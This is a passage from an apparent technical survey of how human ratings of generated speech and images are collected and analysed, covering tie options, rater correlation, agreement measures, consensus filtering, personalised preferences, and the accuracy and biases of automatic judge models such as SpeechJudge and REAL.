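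Projects that use side-by-side choice differ on whether raters can declare a tie. Ma and colleagues required annotators to pick an image. *TECCI* (2026), a test of image editing, asks raters to click the image they would prefer to see if they were using the tool, or "Equally Good/Bad" if both are equally appealing. Raters therefore click the same button for two excellent edits as for two useless ones.

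In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of the same image pairs with and without a tie option. They had built a system that rewrites users' prompts to get better pictures, and compared it with three other rewriters on 2,000 prompts. Fifteen annotators judged which image looked better and which matched the original prompt better. The table gives the majority results for the new system, with a column that splits ties equally between the two sides.

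| Question and rival | Win / tie / loss (%) | Wins plus half the ties | Wins without a tie option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks: Promptist | 54 / 22 / 24 | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Looks: VisualPrompter | 48 / 18 / 34 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Looks: GPT-4o | 53 / 17 / 30 | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Prompt match: Promptist | 36 / 37 / 27 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| Prompt match: VisualPrompter | 39 / 32 / 29 | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Prompt match: GPT-4o | 42 / 23 / 35 | 53.5% | 53.5% |

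The last two columns are almost identical, so annotators who had to choose apparently split about evenly on the tied pairs. This does little harm if the aim is to find out which system is better overall. But a developer who trains a reward model on the forced choices would treat hundreds of nearly random choices as real preferences. The 54.8% figure also doesn't show that the images tied on more than a third of the prompts.

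Leaving out the tie option can be reasonable. *DesignPref* (2025), a study of generated app screens, used a four-point scale with no neutral option to encourage designers to express even subtle preferences. Some raters also overuse ties. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the share of pairs that each painting expert called a tie ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

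A tie can mean that the rater notices no difference or that they notice one and don't care. Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, measured these separately for software that removes noise from recordings. In a triangle test, listeners heard three clips, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. If a share d of the answers came from hearing the difference and the rest were guesses, then

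d + (1 − d)/3 = 0.70

so d is about 0.55. In a separate test with a "no preference" option, listeners chose a side 68% of the time, which suggests that some of those choices were also guesses. But a triangle test is harder because the listener has to remember three clips, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Developers can keep ties in the data by using the Davidson model, which adds a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry formula. For scores r_i and r_j, the probability of a tie is

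P(tie) = ν exp((r_i + r_j)/2) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_j) + ν exp((r_i + r_j)/2)]

The probability that i wins has the same formula, but with exp(r_i) as the numerator. The constant ν reflects how readily raters declare ties. If ν is 0.5, two equally good outputs tie 20% of the time. An output with a one-point lead wins 60% of the time, ties 18% and loses 22%. Among the comparisons with a winner, it wins 73% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

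A tie option also affects reported agreement. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When neither of two annotators declared a tie, they chose the same image 83.8% of the time on average. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. The percentage leaves out the tied pairs, which are likely to be the hardest, and unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance.

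Letting raters choose a tie seems the better default, as long as the analyst checks how often each rater does so. The analyst can split ties evenly between the two options afterwards, but can't tell which forced choices would have been ties.

### Six hundred ratings from twenty people

Suppose 20 listeners each rate 30 clips of a new voice, and the 600 ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error measures how far the average would typically vary if researchers repeated the test with new listeners. If all 600 ratings were independent, it would be

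0.9 / √600 ≈ 0.037

But some listeners are generous and others are strict, so ratings by the same person tend to be alike. If they have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is larger by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (30 − 1) × 0.2 = 6.8

The 600 ratings then carry only as much information as 600/6.8, or about 88, independent ones. The standard error is 0.9/√88, or about 0.096.

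Suppose the developers claim a gain of 0.1 points. The table gives the standard error of that gain in two situations, with the gain divided by its standard error in brackets. A gain normally needs to be about two standard errors to count as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Assuming independent ratings | With a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| New voice against a fixed target of 4.0 | 0.037 (2.7) | 0.096 (1.0) |
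| New voice against an old one, with 20 different listeners for each | 0.052 (1.9) | 0.136 (0.7) |

In the first comparison, the gain is no longer convincing once the calculation allows for the correlation. In the second, the corrected 95% interval runs from about −0.17 to +0.37, so the new voice could easily be worse.

Having the same 20 people rate both voices helps, because a strict listener then marks both down. If the whole correlation came from this strictness, the standard error of the gain would fall to about 0.046, and a gain of 0.1 would be just significant. But listeners also prefer different voices, and if half the correlation came from those preferences, the standard error would be about 0.10 again.

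Having the same listeners rate more clips barely improves precision. Even with unlimited clips per listener, the standard error for one voice would fall only from 0.096 to 0.090, while doubling the number of listeners would reduce it to 0.068. Small panels have long been common. In *Are we using enough listeners?*, Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015) found that over 60% of the papers they examined from a 2014 speech conference used fewer than 20 listeners.

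The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, but Google's repeated tests show errors of a similar size. Camp and colleagues found that MOS results changed by an average of 0.068 points between runs, while the usual formula predicted 0.024. The formula underestimated the change by a factor of 2.8, close to the 2.6 in this example. For direct comparisons, the factor was 1.7.

Their remedy is to resample whole listeners. A computer draws 20 listeners at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and averages all their ratings. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the averages is the standard error. With this method, the predicted change between runs was 0.069 for MOS, almost exactly what the team observed.

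Ratings can also cluster by the person speaking in the clips. *High Frequency Safeguard and Weighted Objective Scoring Bandwidth Extension* (2026) introduces a method for restoring high frequencies missing from recordings. Ten listeners gave it an average of 4.32, compared with 4.21 for an earlier method. The gain was highly significant when the analysis treated every utterance as independent (p = 0.00000005), but not when it compared speakers (p = 0.469). The speaker analysis has fewer data points and could miss a real gain, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

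### Current guidance and what to report

In their 2025 guidance for reviewers of speech synthesis papers, Cooper and colleagues don't prescribe one test format. They advise researchers to choose a test that fits their claim and recruit suitable listeners, so language learners should judge a voice made for them. Researchers should include rival systems in their own test rather than compare MOS results across papers. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equivalent, especially if it was too small or too easy to reveal a difference.

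For MOS, the guidance recommends statistical tests such as the Wilcoxon test, which don't assume that the steps on the scale are equally large. These tests still assume independent observations, so researchers also need to account for clustering. The misleading p-value in the high-frequency study came from a Wilcoxon test.

The guidance also lists the minimum that a paper should report, including the question, the scale, the statistical test, and the numbers of listeners, clips and ratings. Pay isn't on that list, but there are good reasons to add it. A usable report of a listening or viewing test should give:

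- The exact question and all instructions, word for word. Chiang and colleagues found that 51 of 80 speech papers from a 2022 conference gave no instructions.
- Every label and step on the scale, including whether ties were possible. Even the familiar labels vary: in one of Chiang and colleagues' instructions, 1 meant "poor" and 2 meant "bad", and in another they were the other way round.
- The order of the outputs, how the researchers varied it, and which other systems were in the test.
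- The playback level and equipment. Volume affects judgments of naturalness, so the clips should be equally loud.
- The number of raters, how many items each one judged, and how the researchers recruited and screened them, along with their language and location. The same Tacotron 2 clips scored 3.73 with workers in the United States and 2.87 with workers in the United Kingdom.
- The pay, and whether it was by the hour or by the task. Ye and colleagues mention a standard hourly rate but don't give the amount. Chiang and colleagues paid Prolific raters $10 for 200 clips, which came to about $19 an hour under the shortest instruction and less than $12 under the two slowest, so raters who took more care earned less for their time.

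## How far do raters agree, and how many are needed?

When developers compare two voices over hundreds of clips, errors in individual clips' scores largely cancel out. A reward model learns from individual clips, so it matters more whether the few people who rated each clip represent everyone else. In Broukhim and colleagues' study of written and spoken answers, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single listener was .312, meaning that less than a third of the variation in ratings came from the answers. The rest came from the listeners, who differed in strictness, taste and attention.

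### What each extra rater adds

Suppose the variance of a single rating is 1, with .312 due to the answers and .688 to the raters. In an average of k ratings, the part due to the answers is still .312, but the raters' quirks partly cancel out and their part shrinks to .688/k. The reliability of the average is the share of its variance that comes from the answers, or .312/(.312 + .688/k). For any single-rater value r, this becomes

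R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With three listeners, the reliability is therefore 0.936/1.624, or .576. The labels in the table follow a guideline by Koo and Li that the study adopts. The uses in the table are rough suggestions.

| Listeners | Reliability | Label | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .312 | Poor | Large training sets, and comparisons of systems over many answers |
| 3 | .576 | Moderate | Removing the clearly worst answers |
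| 4 | .645 | Moderate | Sorting answers roughly into better and worse |
| 9 | .803 | Good | Scoring individual answers, for example in a test set |
| 20 | .901 | Excellent | Decisions that depend on one answer's score |

Readers had a lower single-rater value of .241. By the same formula, it takes four readers or three listeners to reach .50, and ten readers or seven listeners to reach .75, where the "good" range starts. These counts are approximate. The 95% interval for the listeners' single-rater value runs from .229 to .378, so reaching .75 might take five to eleven listeners.

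Each extra rater adds less than the one before but costs as much. At the study's pay of $12 an hour and 136 seconds per comparison, 10,000 pairs cost about $4,500 with one listener each and $41,000 with nine. For $41,000, a developer could instead collect one opinion on each of 90,000 pairs. Those opinions might train a better reward model because they would cover more kinds of output, but the study didn't test this.

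Choosing a winner may take fewer people than scoring each answer. When the researchers drew raters at random from the panel, the winner stopped changing after an average of 3.3 listeners or 2.9 readers. But they counted the full panel's choice as correct, and a new panel could choose differently.

Adding raters is also a poor way to make up for careless ones. In the follow-up where one voice read out the whole conversation, many raters barely moved the slider, and the single-rater ICC was only .032. By the formula, reaching .75 would take 91 such raters. Finding out why they weren't distinguishing between the answers would take much less effort.

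Averaging does not remove a bias that raters share. If all nine viewers of an image favour an attractive face, their ratings will agree closely, and the ICC will include that agreement in its estimate of reliability.

### Agreement in five other projects

Few projects report an ICC, so it is hard to know how typical .312 is. The table shows how five others measured agreement. Earlier sections covered all of them except *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (Zhong, Ross and colleagues, 2026), in which Scottish and Australian listeners compared synthetic clips with recordings of the same person reading the same words. They marked the segments of words, roughly syllables, where they heard a difference in accent.

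| Source | What raters judged | Raters | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Human-likeness of synthetic dialogues | 6.8 per dialogue on average | Correlation between the averages of two halves of the panel | .53 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Which segments reveal an accent difference | 47 in total, from the accent's own region | Krippendorff's alpha | .19 to .24 |
| Wang and colleagues | Expressive appropriateness of audiobook speech | 18, after joint calibration | ICC for a single rater | .87 |
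| *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* | Which of two images is better | 3 for all 400 pairs | Agreement when neither rater chose a tie | 83.8% |
| Same judgments | Same | Same | Fleiss' kappa, with ties as a third answer | .49 |
| Wu and colleagues (EditReward) | Whether an edit follows the instruction | Trained annotators, four-point scale | Krippendorff's alpha / Fleiss' kappa | .67 / .40 |
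| Same project | Visual quality of the edit | Same | Krippendorff's alpha / Fleiss' kappa | .60 / .31 |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these projects because its values cover different numbers of raters. The .53 for human-likeness describes averages of about 3.4 people, whereas the .87 describes one person. Solving the reliability formula for r gives a single-rater value of about .25 for human-likeness, close to the .241 for readers and .312 for listeners in the study by Broukhim and colleagues.

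The conversion also matters for automatic judges. Shen and colleagues treat .53 as the highest correlation with human ratings that a model could reach. That limit is too low if the model's scores are compared with the average of the full panel. The formula gives the full panel a reliability of about .70, so a perfect predictor would correlate with the panel's average at about .83, the square root of the reliability.

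Measures also differ in how they treat chance, so two tasks can have nearly the same percentage agreement but very different kappas. If each listener marked a fifth of the segments at random, which is close to the actual rate in the accent study, two listeners would agree on 68% of segments, mostly ones that neither had marked. A kappa of .20 would then correspond to raw agreement of about 74%. In the image study, raters agreed on 75.6% of pairs when ties counted as an answer, but kappa was .49.

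The EditReward figures show how the scale affects measured agreement. Fleiss' kappa treats scores of 3 and 4 as just as complete a disagreement as 1 and 4. Wu and colleagues prefer Krippendorff's alpha because it can take the order of the scores into account and treat 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement. On either measure, raters agreed more about whether an edit followed the instruction than about how good it looked. That comparison is fair because the raters, images and scale were the same.

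Agreement also depends on how much the material varies in quality. If the variance in quality between answers in the study by Broukhim and colleagues had been half as large, and the listeners had made the same errors, the single-rater ICC would have fallen from .312 to .156/(.156 + .688), or .185. A test of several excellent voices will therefore usually show less agreement than a test that includes a broken one.

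The audiobook raters' agreement of .87 was measured on the same clips they had received joint feedback on, so they may have agreed less on the stories they rated afterwards.

Sometimes a low agreement figure reflects only how the researchers coded the choices. Broukhim and colleagues also calculated an alpha of .010 for which answer listeners preferred, but they had labelled each choice by whether the answer came first or second. Half the listeners heard the answers in the opposite order, so two people who preferred the same answer could be recorded as disagreeing.

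An average rating can be usable even when individual raters agree little. In the accent study, about 12 listeners rated each voice. With that many listeners, an alpha of .20 gives a reliability of .75 for the share who marked a segment, if alpha behaves roughly like a single-rater ICC. Zhong and colleagues note that earlier studies found similar agreement when people marked errors in prosody or emphasised words.

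### Is disagreement noise or taste?

The reliability formula treats every difference between raters as an error, but some differences are real preferences. If listeners split evenly between two clips, they may have opposite tastes or they may be guessing, and adding listeners only makes the 50% estimate more precise. To tell which, researchers need each listener to judge the same pair several times. If the listeners repeat their choices, their tastes differ, but if half switch, they were probably guessing.

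*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) analysed ratings from 553 people, each of whom had rated at least 100 artworks. After accounting for what raters had in common, 62% of the variance in ratings remained. The study then split the artworks into halves and calculated how much more each person liked abstract art than figurative art in each half. The two results correlated at .96, so this preference was a stable taste.

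The typical person rated 479 artworks, and averaging so many ratings removes most of the noise. Individual ratings could still be erratic, so the .96 doesn't show that the remaining 62% was nearly all taste.

*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) gives some reason to think individual raters are inconsistent. Models trained on one person's ratings of art predicted that person's other ratings with correlations of only .20 to .40, which the study attributes to noise or inconsistency in the ratings. It also suggests that personal models would need far more data from each person, so the low correlations may be partly due to too little training data.

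How much taste people share depends on the subject. In the same analysis of individual differences, 46% of the variance remained for photographs, compared with 62% for art. *Beautiful secrets* (2022) cites an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin in which the average correlation between two people's preferences was .46 for real-world images and .20 for abstract ones. A panel large enough for product photographs may therefore be too small for abstract art.

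### Voices tuned to the listener

If disagreement about voices is partly taste, people should prefer a voice adjusted to them. Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026) tested this in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* with 30 Chinese, Indonesian and Japanese participants. Their text-to-speech system represents each emotion, such as "happy" or "sad", as a pair of numbers for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is).

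Each participant moved the points to suit their own perception. The system played several versions of a sentence, and the participant selected those that best matched an emotion such as anger. The system kept the settings of the selected versions and made new ones by averaging them and adding a small random change. The random changes became smaller each round, and most people were satisfied within three rounds. Participants did this for seven emotions, with three sentences each.

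Fifteen of the participants then compared speech that used their own settings with speech that used average settings from American recordings. They didn't know which was which, and they preferred their own version 76% of the time.

Another 15 people, who hadn't adjusted anything, compared the American settings with the average settings from each of the three cultures. They preferred the Chinese settings 64.8% of the time, the Indonesian 69.8% and the Japanese 65.6%. When participants ranked the three cultures' settings against each other, they chose their own culture's 65% to 70% of the time. If these were first choices, guessing would have given 33%.

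The 76% combines a personal effect with a cultural one, since an Indonesian participant's settings differ from the American average partly because the participant is Indonesian. The Bradley-Terry model can roughly separate the two effects. If the cultural settings beat the American ones 67% of the time and the personal settings beat them 76% of the time, the personal settings should beat the cultural ones about 61% of the time. With two separate groups of 15 listeners, the true figure could easily be near 50%. Comparing each person's settings with the average for their own culture would test the personal effect directly.

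These differences may also reflect perception more than liking. Participants chose the clip that best expressed an emotion, and Japanese participants tended to place negative emotions at lower arousal than raters in the American data did. An American and a Japanese listener could both want a sad voice and still disagree about which clip is sad. Neither would be making an error that a larger panel could average out.

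### Images tuned to the viewer

Unlike the voice study, an equivalent study of images includes a comparison with other people's settings. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings from roughly 200 people, with 15 ratings for each image. They trained a model to predict how much a given person would like an image, using that person's earlier ratings and details such as age and nationality.

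They then used the predictor to improve prompts for six people. In each round, a language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, an image generator drew each one, and the predictor chose the image it predicted the person would like most. The process ran for up to five rounds, each starting from the previous round's winning prompt. The final images went into 7,650 blind comparisons. The last column shows the expected share of wins against the image from the original prompt, calculated from each Elo rating.

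| Image | Elo rating | Expected wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to one of the other people | 1038 | 53% |
| From the original prompt | 1016 | 50% |
| Tuned to HPSv3, a general preference model | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned to Q-Align, a general quality model | 922 | 37% |

Viewers liked images tuned to themselves best, but only by 27 points over images tuned to somebody else, a win rate of about 54%. Images tuned to another person still achieved nearly half of the gain over the original image, so the tuning partly reflected tastes that most of the group shared. Six people are too few to show how much a typical viewer would benefit.

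Another test isolates personal taste more clearly by using only pairs of images on which two people had opposite preferences. A model that gives each image the same score for everyone can't get more than half of these right. The personalised model got 61.4% right for people in its training data and 55.2% right for new people, given 15 ratings from each. If the disagreements had been pure noise, information about a person would not have helped predict which image they preferred.

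Personal taste added little to predictions about ordinary pairs. For new people, the personalised model chose the image they had rated higher in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which used no information about them. Developers with only a few ratings per person can therefore predict preferences almost as well from shared taste.

### Keeping only the pairs that people agree on

Many dataset builders remove the comparisons on which raters disagree. For most of HPDv3, Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 annotators judge each pair and required at least 90% of them to agree. With nine annotators, all nine have to choose the same image, because eight out of nine is only 89%. With 19, at least 18 have to agree.

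The effect depends on how the wider population would vote. The table shows the chance that a pair passes the rule, assuming the annotators are a random sample of that population.

| People who prefer image A | Pair kept, 9 annotators | Pair kept, 19 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 13% | 8% |
| 95% | 63% | 75% |

The rule is very good at removing noise. Pairs that people can't tell apart almost never pass, and the remaining labels nearly always match the majority's choice. With one annotator per pair, a fifth of the labels would go against the majority on pairs where people split 80–20. A reward model trained on clean labels needs fewer examples to learn, for instance, that people dislike images of hands with six fingers.

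Filtering removes minority taste along with noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer golden light and 20% prefer plain daylight. With unfiltered votes, one label in five would favour daylight, and a reward model could learn that the preference for golden light is moderate. After filtering, only about one such pair in ten remains, and nearly all its labels favour golden light. The reward model may then learn that everyone prefers golden light. Filtering could likewise remove pairs of sad voices rated by a mixed panel of American and Japanese listeners.

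Filtering also removes hard cases. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4, and a 95% preference to about 2.9. A reward model trained mostly on near-unanimous pairs has few examples of small differences to learn from, but developers of good generators mostly need to choose between outputs that are close in quality.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better labels. Ma and colleagues report average agreement of 76.5% for HPDv3, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, and conclude that the new dataset is better constructed. But the entry test compared annotators' choices with those of professional artists, which favoured annotators who think alike. HPDv3 also covers a wider range of image quality, which makes some pairs easier to judge. Each label in its Midjourney portion came from a single user rather than a panel.

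By contrast, when Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for EditReward, they favoured groups of edits with small differences in score and had three experts rate each one. Krippendorff's alpha was .66 for instruction following and .61 for visual quality, about the same as in the rest of their data. This suggests the experts scored the harder groups about as consistently, although alpha doesn't show how often they agreed on which of two close edits was better.

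Researchers can also remove noise while keeping differences in taste. In one analysis, Maerten and colleagues dropped pairs of images that the same person had scored almost equally, and their model's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. This filter keeps a pair on which two people strongly disagree, because each has a clear preference. A consensus filter would drop that pair and keep one on which everyone had the same slight preference.

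The same model's accuracy jumped when the test pairs changed, so accuracy figures are comparable only if the benchmarks filter their pairs in the same way.

If dataset builders publish every vote with an anonymous code for each rater, developers can decide for themselves how much disagreement to remove. A developer who wants to catch deformed hands can keep only the pairs on which raters nearly all agreed, and one who wants to offer several styles of voice can look for groups of listeners whose preferences consistently differ. Neither is possible if the dataset records only the winner of each pair.

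## Can a model stand in for the human raters?

Human ratings are expensive, and a developer may want to repeat a test for every new version of a voice. Many developers therefore use an automatic judge, a model that scores or compares outputs in place of human raters. How well its results match human ratings depends on how developers built it and how close the outputs are in quality.

### Four ways to build a judge

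The oldest type of model for rating speech is a score predictor, such as UTMOS or NISQA. Developers train a neural network on clips that listeners have rated so that it can estimate the MOS of a new clip.

A second type is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which learns from people's choices between clips. Developers often build it on an audio language model, a language model that can take in sound.

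A third option, which needs no training, is to give two clips to a general-purpose model such as Gemini and ask which is better. Manakul and colleagues tested such judges in AudioJudge and found that the order of the clips and the length of their transcripts could affect the model's choice.

The newest type is an audio language model fine-tuned to write out a comparison of two clips' rhythm, intonation and clarity, then score both or choose one. The written comparison varies from run to run, so developers can also run the model ten times and take a majority vote.

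### SpeechJudge

For *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips. Six open-source TTS models copied voices from short recordings and read new texts in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. The recordings included ordinary, emotional, accented and whispered speech, as well as the voices of video-game characters.

A data-labelling company in China supplied 69 trained annotators. For each pair of clips, they marked whether either clip had missing, extra or wrong words, then compared the two for naturalness on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Two people judged each pair, and a third also judged it if they disagreed. The team estimates the market value of this work at about $70,000.

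Two annotators picked at random gave the same answer on 50.7% of pairs when ties counted as an answer, and on 69.0% without ties. For ordinary speech, they agreed on 74.4% of Chinese pairs but 61.7% of English ones, probably because most annotators were native Mandarin speakers.

When one clip was much easier to understand, annotators tended to choose it regardless of its delivery. The team therefore dropped pairs with very different word error rates. It also dropped ties, which left 44,000 pairs. It used 42,000 of these for training and 1,000, on which all the annotators had agreed, for a benchmark.

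To train a reasoning judge, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write an analysis and a verdict for every training pair. The verdict matched the annotators' choice on 25,000 pairs, and the team trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni, to reproduce the analyses of those pairs. For the other 17,000, the team trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the annotators' clip and −1 for choosing the other. The judge therefore learned which clips to choose partly from people, but its style of explanation came from Gemini.

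The table shows how often each method picked the annotators' choice on the benchmark, where guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Choose the clip with higher speaker similarity | 44.5% |
| Choose the clip with the higher UTMOS score | 53.7% |
| Choose the clip with the lower word error rate | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio, no extra training | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 69.1% |
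| Bradley-Terry reward model | 72.7% |
| Reasoning judge | 77.2% |
| Reasoning judge, majority of ten runs | 79.4% |

The judge scored 77.2% on a benchmark that contains only unanimous pairs, which are easier. The annotators' 69.0% covers all the pairs without ties, so the two figures don't show that the judge beats people. It would be fairer to compare the judge with how often one more annotator would side with two who had already agreed.

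When three people choose between two clips, either all three agree or exactly two of them do. If u is the share of pairs on which all three agree, the chance a that two of them picked at random agree is

a = u + (1 − u)/3

so u = 1.5a − 0.5. The third person sides with two who agreed on a share u/a of pairs. For a = 0.69, that is 78%. The benchmark has more than its share of English and mixed-language pairs, and doing the calculation separately for each language and style gives about 74%. The judge is therefore roughly as good as one more annotator from the same pool. A perfect judge would do better still, because it would predict the majority's choice without any individual's lapses.

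The judge did worse in a test far from its training data. Two voice actors recorded 500 sentences, and a commercial system generated the same sentences in cloned versions of their voices. The reasoning judge chose the human recording as more natural in 62.4% of pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model did so in 50.4%. Nobody asked listeners which clip they preferred, so the clone may really have sounded better in some of the pairs counted as errors.

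### Measurements as evidence

Shen and colleagues trained their judge, GSRM, on explanations based on measured pitch, loudness and duration, because they doubted that general audio models could pick up such details. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate dialogues, either from the recordings or from a written list of the measurements. Its scores matched human ratings poorly in both cases, but slightly better with the list. This suggests that the main difficulty is extracting details from sound rather than reasoning about them.

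The next table gives correlations with human ratings of human-likeness. The familiar dialogues came from the system that supplied GSRM's training data, and the unfamiliar ones from a different system.

| Judge | Familiar system | Unfamiliar system |
|---|---|---|
| UTMOSv2, an existing score predictor | −.191 | .196 |
| Score predictor trained on the same human ratings | .384 | .236 |
| GSRM | .401 | .465 |
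| One half of the human panel against the other | .533 | .532 |

GSRM was barely better than the specially trained score predictor on the familiar system, but far better on the unfamiliar one. The second result matters more to developers, who usually want to evaluate voices created after the model was trained. When the team removed the sentence-by-sentence evidence from the training explanations and kept only the overall assessment, the correlation on the unfamiliar system fell by about .08.

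A perfect judge would correlate with the full panel's average at about .83, by the previous section's estimate, and GSRM's correlation is a little over half that.

### Tying a verdict to moments in the audio

A model that explains its judgment in writing can mention a strange pause that isn't in the clip and still make the right choice. In *REAL*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by training a judge model on explanations that refer to particular moments in the clip.

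Two audio models analysed each pair separately, while a third matched every character of the text to its time in the recording. A coordinating language model then compared the two analyses. If only one analysis included a bad pause, it had both models recheck that stretch of audio. The team kept only the reports whose final choice matched the human label, which left about 12,000 Chinese pairs from the SpeechJudge data. It then trained a single model to write such reports, with time markers inserted into the audio every two seconds.

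Song and colleagues tested judges on two sets of Chinese pairs. The first was 400 pairs from SpeechJudge's benchmark, where the differences are fairly clear. The second was 207 pairs from four strong recent TTS systems. Ten people judged each of these, and the team kept only pairs on which at least seven agreed.

The table also includes a benchmark from *UniSRM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a judge trained to score several qualities of each clip before choosing between them. The judge's training labels came largely from Gemini, and the benchmark keeps only pairs on which most human checkers agreed with Gemini's label. This may favour a judge trained on such labels.

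| Judge | SpeechJudge benchmark | UniSRM benchmark | REAL, clear differences | REAL, subtle differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | 77% | 57% | 83% | 58% |
| UniSRM | – | 65% | 81% | 63% |
| REAL | – | – | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 60% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 80% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | – | – | 80% | 68% |

SpeechJudge's accuracy at choosing the better of two clips ranges from 57% to 83%, depending on the pairs. A judge's accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the pairs it was tested on. The clips in the subtle pairs are closer in quality than those in the clear pairs, and they also come from newer systems. We can't tell from the results which difference lowered SpeechJudge's accuracy more.

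With 207 subtle pairs, each accuracy in the last column has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the top four judges can't be ranked reliably and SpeechJudge may be only slightly better than guessing. The human annotators did better than any of the judges. For every pair, at least seven of the ten annotators chose the winner, so an average annotator matched the majority at least 70% of the time. This figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because their own votes helped to decide the majority.

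The time markers added about 1.5 points to REAL's accuracy. The tests score only the final choice, so they don't show whether the moments in REAL's reports are the ones that bothered listeners.

### Image judges

Early image reward models such as PickScore extended the caption-matching network CLIP. HPSv3, which Ma and colleagues trained on their HPDv3 dataset, instead uses Qwen2-VL, a language model that can also take in images. For each image and prompt, HPSv3 produces an expected score and a spread that shows how uncertain the score is.

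HPSv3 compares two images by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the scores each image might have. If the expected scores are 2 and 1 with no uncertainty, the first image has a 73% chance of being preferred. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 62%. When annotators contradict each other, training can therefore increase the standard deviations instead of forcing the expected scores apart.

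However, the spread doesn't show why raters disagree. It could be equally wide whether nobody can tell two images apart or viewers have clear but opposite preferences.

Ma and colleagues also use HPSv3 to select images. They run the same prompt through several generators, find the generator with the highest average HPSv3 score, then generate more images with it and keep the best by HPSv3 score. EditReward, a newer reward model for edited images, was trained on separate scores for instruction following and visual quality, so it can in principle distinguish a faithful edit from an attractive one.

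### What sways a speech judge?

Accuracy figures don't show what kinds of mistakes a judge makes. *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, the 2026 audit, changed one property of speech at a time and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed. It covered six judges: both versions of SpeechJudge, UniSRM, another specialised judge called SQ-LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. SpeechJudge's Bradley-Terry version scores only single clips, while the other five can compare pairs.

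The audit made three main changes:

- **Loudness.** Four TTS systems produced 80 sentences, and the researchers made each clip 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. Six decibels doubles the amplitude of the signal and changes nothing else.
- **Wording.** The same voice read a simplified sentence and the longer original with the same meaning, in 149 pairs.
- **Emotion.** Ten people had recorded the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry deliveries. The researchers equalised the loudness and trimmed the silence at both ends.

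Each judge compared every pair in both orders. Fifteen listeners also compared 60 of the pairs, choosing the clip with "better overall naturalness and speech quality" or declaring a tie. The table shows how often listeners and judges chose the changed clip, with a tie counting as half. The judges' figures cover all the pairs, not just the listeners' 60. They are averages over the five judges that compare pairs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

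| Changed clip | Compared with | Listeners | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | Original loudness | .612 | .578 (.541–.616) |
| Richer wording | Simplified wording | .547 | .707 (.570–.846) |
| Sad | Neutral | .217 | .403 (.328–.555) |
| Happy | Neutral | .407 | .531 (.470–.598) |

All five model judges favoured the louder clip, and the human listeners favoured it slightly more strongly. On this point the judges were a fair substitute for people. But the two clips were otherwise identical, so neither group's preference was evidence of voice quality. Developers can avoid this problem by equalising loudness before any test, with people or with models.

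Listeners were split almost evenly between the simplified and richer wording, while every model judge favoured the richer sentence. Length didn't explain the judges' preference. When the researchers padded the simplified clip with silence to match the longer one, or repeated its speech, the judges didn't favour the result over the original simplified clip. They still chose the richer sentence over the padded one at a rate of .70. Telling Gemini 3.1 to ignore length barely changed its preference, from .701 to .695. A TTS developer can avoid this bias by having both voices read the same text, but it could distort a comparison of assistants that write their own replies.

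Listeners clearly disliked sad delivery, and most of the judges also favoured neutral over sad, though less strongly. With happy delivery, UniSRM, SQ-LLM and Gemini 3.1 favoured the happy clip, while listeners leaned toward the neutral one. The listeners' lean is weak evidence, because it comes from only 15 pairs and wasn't statistically significant. Still, anyone who uses such a judge to choose an assistant's voice may end up with a more cheerful one than listeners want. A sad reading may be natural for sad news, but the listeners had no story or situation to judge it against.

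The audit found no stable preference for speakers of one gender or accent. It used only English clips and a limited set of voices, so this doesn't show that the judges are fair to every group of speakers.

### Do the stated reasons help?

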